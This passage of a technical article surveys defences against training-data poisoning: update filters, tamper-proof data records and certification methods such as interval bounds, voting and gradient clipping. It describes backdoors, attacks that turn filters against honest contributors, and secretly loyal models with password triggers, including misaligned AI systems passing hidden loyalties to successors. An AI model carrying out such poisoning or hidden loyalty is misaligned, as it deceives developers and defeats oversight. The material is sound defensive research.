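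So and colleagues tested two remedies. The first forbids changes to safety rules. In the second environment, freezing the most important rule kept all six loops protected and lowered success by 5 points. But the developer has to know which text matters for safety, and a new instruction elsewhere can still undermine that text. The second remedy removes each safeguard in turn and checks that the rest still prevent harm. This took 30 extra runs per safeguard, and in the second environment it lowered success by 35 points because the gate kept rules that reduced success.

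A model's weights may contain overlapping safeguards too. For example, a model might refuse a request because it detects both the topic and the user's intention. An update filter that measures only refusals would accept a step that destroyed one of these mechanisms, and unlike the gates in the study, it wouldn't require the step to improve anything. To check for this, a developer could disable parts of the model and test whether it still refuses. But each disabled part would require another run of the check set, and choosing the parts would require a much better understanding of the model than writing a list of rules does.

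### Turning the filter against honest data

Attackers can also use a filter's rejections to do harm. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues planned to study poisoning that raises a detector's false alarm rate. The corresponding attack on an update filter would make it reject so much data that the model stops learning. The rest of this discussion is inference from how the filter works.

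The attack is easier against small training jobs. To block all 65,000 batches in the earlier example, an attacker would need at least 65,000 poisoned documents, 260 times as many as the backdoor required, and each one would have to make a batch of 4 million tokens fail. A fine-tuning job with 1,000 small batches would require only 1,000 examples, each making up a much larger share of its batch.

An attacker may also be able to get honest contributors excluded. Suppose a filter accepts an update only if the resulting model's failure rate is at most 2 percentage points above that of a fixed reference model. The attacker's updates raise the rate by 1.9 points in small steps, and the filter accepts them all. It then rejects any honest update that appears to raise the rate by another 0.2 points, even if that rise is only noise. If the developer lowers a contributor's rating after every rejection,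 honest contributors are penalized and the attacker is not.

Batches that mix several sources cause a similar problem. If an attacker's examples cause 10% of the batches to fail, honest sources will also have about 10% of their batches rejected. The developer can still identify the attacker by comparing rejection rates over time, since every batch with the attacker's data fails. This stops working if the attacker uses a new account for each example.

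The developer also has to decide what happens after a long series of rejections. If the software eventually accepts an update anyway, an attacker only has to keep trying. If it stops training, the attacker has blocked the model's progress. A reasonable compromise is to continue on trusted data while people examine a sample of the rejected batches. They could not read everything, because with a false rejection rate of 1%, the filter would reject about 650 of the 65,000 batches by mistake, or about 1.6 million documents at 2,400 per batch.

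### Secretly loyal models and records of training data

The most serious of these failures would be a capable model that secretly serves one person or group. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, considers attackers such as foreign governments, company employees and misaligned AI systems. These attackers might train a model to pursue a hidden goal all the time, or only after it receives a password. If AI systems did most AI development, a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to its successors.

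The note argues that such attacks could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research. In January 2026, its author thought that black-box tests could probably still detect a secret loyalty, but that this might change as models got better at keeping secrets. A password would be harder to find, for the same reason any unknown trigger is hard to find.

Forethought recommends that companies prevent anyone from secretly replacing a deployed model, run black-box and white-box tests on finished models, and keep tamper-proof records of all training data. The author suspected that leading companies were doing only the testing. If a company skips the other two measures, an attacker could swap in a different model or add data that never appears in the official dataset. An update filter has the same weakness, because it can't reject data that bypasses it.

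A useful record for an update filter would contain each batch, the random numbers used in training, the test results and the decision to accept or reject. Each entry could include a short digital fingerprint of the previous one, with copies of the fingerprints kept outside the company, so that later changes would be visible. Storage would be a minor expense, since the 260 billion tokens in the earlier example take up about one terabyte at four bytes per token. It would be much harder to build a system that captures every source of training data and that employees can't bypass.

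If someone later discovered a backdoor, the developer could search the record for the trigger, find out who supplied the poisoned documents, and retrain from a checkpoint saved before the first of them was used. If the poison entered early, this would mean repeating most of the training. The search would also be difficult if the poison looked harmless, as the lists of numbers did. Forethought therefore suggests extra caution with data created partway through training, since an attacker with access to the unfinished model could tailor harmless-looking examples to it.

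## What can be proved about a model trained on poisoned data?

An update filter can guarantee any property that it checks exactly, however much of the training data is poisoned, but no others. Certification instead assumes a limit on what an attacker can change and bounds what the finished model could do, even on inputs nobody tested. So far, researchers have certified only small models, or the later layers of somewhat larger ones.

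### The filter's guarantee

Let *P* be a property, such as answering a fixed list of 1,000 questions correctly, and let *w*ₜ be the weights after step *t*. The proof takes two lines:

1. *P* holds for *w*₀, because the developer checked the starting model.
2. If *P* holds for *w*ₜ, it also holds for *w*ₜ₊₁, because the filter either showed that the new weights have *P* or kept the old ones.

So the final model has *P* after any number of steps. The argument doesn't depend on the data, so it holds even if an attacker wrote every example. For a fixed list of questions, it works for a language model of any size, as long as the model always chooses its most probable answer. Proving a property for every input in a region requires formal verification, which only works for much smaller networks.

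This guarantee does not ensure that the model learns anything, since a filter that rejects every step also satisfies it by returning the starting model. One exact test at the end of training would prove just as much about the final model, but testing every step also protects the versions people use before training ends and keeps the progress made before a bad step. *P* must compare each model with a fixed standard, because small losses can add up if the filter compares each model only with the previous one.

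When the check uses a random sample of inputs, the guarantee is only probabilistic. Suppose each test has at most an *α* chance of passing a model that lacks *P*. Then the chance that the filter accepts such a model at any point in *T* steps is at most *Tα*. To keep this bound at 1% over 10,000 steps, *α* has to be one in a million.

### Bounding every model an attacker could produce

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to certify a whole training run, and *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extended it. The developer first sets a limit on the attack, for example up to 100 altered examples per batch. The method then replaces each weight with an interval that contains every value the weight could have under such an attack, and updates these intervals at every training step.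 The starting weights, the order of the data and the training settings must stay fixed.

Suppose a model has one weight *w*, which starts at 0, and each example's loss is ½(*w* − *y*)², where *y* is the example's label, so the gradient is *w* − *y*. Every batch has four examples with label 1, and the attacker may change one label per batch to any value between 0 and 1. The learning rate is 0.5.

In the first step, three gradients are −1 and the fourth lies between −1 and 0. The average therefore lies between −1 and −0.75, and the new weight lies between 0.375 and 0.5.

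For the second step, the method uses the rule

new lower end = old lower end − learning rate × highest possible average gradient

new upper end = old upper end − learning rate × lowest possible average gradient

The average gradient now lies between −0.625 and −0.25, so the calculated interval for the new weight is 0.5 to 0.8125. The weight can only reach values between 0.5625 and 0.75. The calculated interval is too wide because it combines the lowest old weight with a gradient that occurs only at the highest old weight.

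This error compounds. After ten steps the calculated interval is about 14 wide, although the true range never gets wider than 0.25.

In a neural network, the method calculates such ranges for every layer's output and then for every gradient. After training, it calculates the range of the model's outputs for a given input. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no attack within the budget could have changed the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which this proof holds.

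### How quickly the bounds loosen

The interval method usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units to predict household electricity use. They obtained useful bounds on its error even when the attacker could slightly alter all 10,000 examples in a batch. Larger networks and higher learning rates loosened the bounds, while larger batches tightened them because a fixed number of poisoned examples then had less effect.

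In another test, they fine-tuned the last part of a small image classifier to recognize an additional eye disease in retinal scans. Once the attacker could mislabel about 600 of the 6,000 images in each batch, certified accuracy fell to the model's accuracy before fine-tuning, so the developer could no longer prove that fine-tuning had helped. The method also gave bounds for a network that predicts steering angles from road images, again with only its later layers trained.

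These results depend on short training runs. The retinal model went through its data twice, and a handwritten-digit classifier in the same work took three steps, each on all 60,000 images. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. The intervals also treat each weight separately, so the calculation can assume the attacker poisons different examples for different weights, which no real attacker could do.

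More exact calculations take much longer. On a problem with 128 training points, 10 weights and one changed label, the interval method took 2 seconds, and the widths of its final intervals added up to 340. Sosnin and colleagues reduced that total to 15 by treating the whole training run as one optimization problem, which took 54 minutes.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) took this approach further. Its formulation has a yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker changes each example, and equations for every training step and the final test. Solving it gives the most damaging attack allowed and a proof that no other allowed attack does more damage.

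The tests covered only linear models, on datasets with at most 320 training examples. With 100 examples, the solver found the exact answer within an hour only when the attacker could change fewer than six labels. When the attacker could change six or more, the solver still gave a valid limit, but not necessarily the tightest one. The earlier, faster methods could not certify any predictions in any of these tests.

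### Attackers who watch the model learn

An attacker who observes a model during training can choose each poisoned example in response to what the model has just learned. Interval bounds account for this by using the worst case for every batch, but they tend to become useless in long runs. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the average harm over an endless run. This bound holds if each new example has a fixed chance of being poisoned and the attacker must choose poisoned examples from a limited set.

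Their proof looks for a function *λ* of the weights and a number *c* such that

harm(*w*) + expected *λ*(new *w*) − *λ*(*w*) ≤ *c*

for all weights and every allowed poisoned example. Adding this up over many steps cancels every *λ* term except the first and the last. Divided by the number of steps, those two become negligible, so the average harm is at most *c*.

For example, suppose a model estimates an average from a stream of numbers:

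new *w* = (1 − *η*)*w* + *ηz*

where *z* is the latest number and *η* the learning rate. The honest numbers are all 0. With probability 5%, the attacker chooses *z*, which must lie between −10 and 10. Let the harm be |*w*|, the distance from the correct answer, and let *λ*(*w*) be |*w*|/*η*. The expected change in *λ* is then at most 0.05 × 10 − |*w*|, so *c* is 0.5. No strategy can push the average error above 0.5, however cleverly the attacker reacts.

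Bose and colleagues calculated such limits for linear image classifiers with 1% to 5% of the training data poisoned. They also tested a linear reward model, which used text features from BERT, an early language model, to predict how people would rate a chatbot's answers. Some training settings gave much higher limits than others, and the researchers' attacks did more damage with those settings. A developer could therefore use the calculation to choose safer settings. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work.

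### Outvoting the poison

Another approach limits how many models each poisoned example can affect. The developer divides the data into separate shares, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on every prediction. An added example enters only one share, so it can change only one vote. Suppose 1,000 models vote, with 700 votes for the winning answer and 200 for the runner-up. Each changed vote narrows the gap by at most two, so fewer than 250 poisoned examples can't change the result, whatever they contain.

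Deep partition aggregation, a voting method, gave stronger guarantees than interval bounds in every comparison by Sosnin and colleagues, which used handwritten digits with changed labels. But it needed 3,000 models and about 20 hours, while the interval method took a few seconds. Splitting the 60,000 images among the models also left each with only 20 to learn from.

In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train each model on a random sample of the data and add random noise to the examples. If 1% of the data is poisoned and each model trains on 50 examples, about 60% of the models get no poisoned examples (0.99⁵⁰). The noise weakens the poison's effect on the rest, provided the attacker can change each example only slightly.

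They also certified predictions against backdoors, where the attacker also adds a small trigger to the test image. On the task of telling ones from sevens, they certified correct predictions for over 45% of test images when 2% of the training data was poisoned. An earlier method that added noise to the whole dataset, without sampling, certified none when more than 0.5% was poisoned.

Adding noise helped only against small changes. For handwritten digits, its advantage over sampling alone almost disappeared when the attacker could make changes of size 2 instead of 1. Size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The method also needed 10,000 models for digits and 1,000 for color images.

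Voting would be hard to apply to the main training of a language model. To withstand the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to create a backdoor in the earlier experiments, the correct answer would need a lead of more than 500 votes, which requires over 500 models, each trained on less than a five-hundredth of the text. Voting on free text is also harder than voting on labels, because two good answers rarely have the same wording. Voting seems more practical for fine-tuning, where many small LoRA adapters could share one trusted base model, though each request would still need hundreds of answers.

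### Clipping gradients and adding noise

A developer can also limit each example's influence within a single model. The software clips each example's gradient, shortening it if it exceeds a fixed length, then averages the gradients in the batch and adds random noise to the average. Clipping limits how far one example can move the weights in a step, and the noise hides much of the remaining effect.

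This procedure comes from differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one example. In the simplest form of differential privacy, replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^*ε*, where a smaller *ε* means stronger privacy. Replacing *k* examples changes it by at most a factor of e^(*kε*).

Suppose training on clean data would produce a harmful model with probability 1%, and *ε* is 0.1. With 10 poisoned examples, that probability is at most 2.7%. With 250, the 1% is multiplied by e²⁵, or about 70 billion, so the limit is far above 100% and guarantees nothing. Keeping the limit at 2.7% would require an *ε* of 0.004, and the extra noise needed to achieve that would make it much harder for the model to learn. In practice, training usually satisfies a weaker definition that also allows a small probability of failure.

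Clipping and noise can help even when the guarantee is useless. Hong and colleagues found that the combination, even with too little noise for meaningful privacy, made models more resistant to indiscriminate poisoning, although one strong attack still worked.

Noise doesn't always help. Bose and colleagues report that it reduced an attacker's damage when a model estimated the average of 20-dimensional data, which is puzzling because the limit they calculate rises as noise increases. In their model, an attacker could ignore the noise and do the same damage, and the noise would add random error.

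Clipping also helps with certification. If an attacker can replace examples with anything, a single gradient could be arbitrarily large and the intervals would be unbounded. Sosnin and colleagues therefore clip every entry of each gradient to between −*κ* and *κ*. Replacing *n* examples in a batch of *b* can then change each entry of the average by at most 2*nκ*/*b*. With 10 replaced examples in a batch of 10,000 and *κ* = 0.5, the maximum change is 0.001 per step, not counting the effects of poisoning in earlier steps.

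### How the guarantees compare

| Method | What it assumes about the attacker | What it guarantees | Cost | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with exact checks | Cannot change the check set or test code | The checked property holds | One check per step | Any size for a fixed list of inputs; about 10 million weights for a region of inputs |
| Interval bounds | Alters a limited number of examples per batch | Limits on the model's behavior for any chosen input | Usually less than twice normal training | Steering network with only its later layers trained |
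| Exact certification | Alters a limited number of examples in total | The exact worst case | Up to an hour for very small datasets | Linear models with about ten weights |
| Bounds for adaptive attackers | Poisons each example with a fixed probability, from a limited set | A limit on average harm in the long run | Solving an optimization problem for each training setting | Linear models using image or text features |
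| Voting over separate shares | Adds a limited number of examples with any content | Individual predictions stay the same | Thousands of models | 3,000 digit classifiers |
| Voting over noisy random samples | Alters a limited share of examples | Individual predictions stay the same, with 99.9% confidence | 1,000 to 10,000 models | Small image classifiers |
| Clipping and noise | Replaces a limited number of examples | The probability of any outcome changes by a limited factor | Separate gradients for each example, and some accuracy | Small classifiers in poisoning tests |

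Only the filter's guarantee holds when the attacker controls all the data, but the developer has to choose the property in advance. The other methods can cover questions that come up after training, but they assume a limit on the attacker, which a developer who scrapes the web can only guess. A certificate against backdoors also needs a limit on how much the trigger can change the input. This limit makes sense for small changes to an image, but it is hard to define for a phrase added to a prompt.

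### Could a filter shrink the certified region?

A filter can make certification easier if it restricts what the calculation has to consider. In the one-weight example, suppose the filter rejects any step that would move the weight outside the range 0 to 1. The certified interval is then at most 1 wide, however long training lasts, whereas the unfiltered calculation gave a width of 14 after ten steps. For a real network, the certified weight intervals of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues could serve as such limits.

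Filtering individual examples can also help. In the stream of numbers, rejecting anything outside the range from −2 to 2 would lower the limit on the average error from 0.5 to 0.1. Bose and colleagues point out that the attacker's allowed set can be defined to exclude examples that outlier detection would catch. This gives a direct way to combine a filter with a certificate. In their classification experiments, however, they limit only the size of each example. A real filter would also reject some honest examples, and the calculation would have to account for the resulting bias.

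Rejecting whole steps can also make the certified region larger. Without a filter, the weight in the first example is guaranteed to be at least 0.5 after two steps. With one, the weight may stay at 0 if the attacker can trigger a rejection at both steps. The calculation must then cover every combination of accepted and rejected steps, unless the developer can prove that no allowed poison triggers the filter.

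Abstract Gradient Training can also bound how much a model could change if up to *n* examples were missing from its training data. Sosnin and colleagues intended this for people who ask a company to delete their data. The same calculation may offer a partial solution to the problem of filters wrongly discarding individual examples, by bounding the harm this could do. In a comparison on a simple two-dimensional problem, the bounds were tighter for missing examples than for altered ones.

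Checks on behavior are harder to include, because intervals can't represent the irregular set of weights that pass them. An exact optimization method could include these checks as additional constraints, but that would make the problem even harder to solve.
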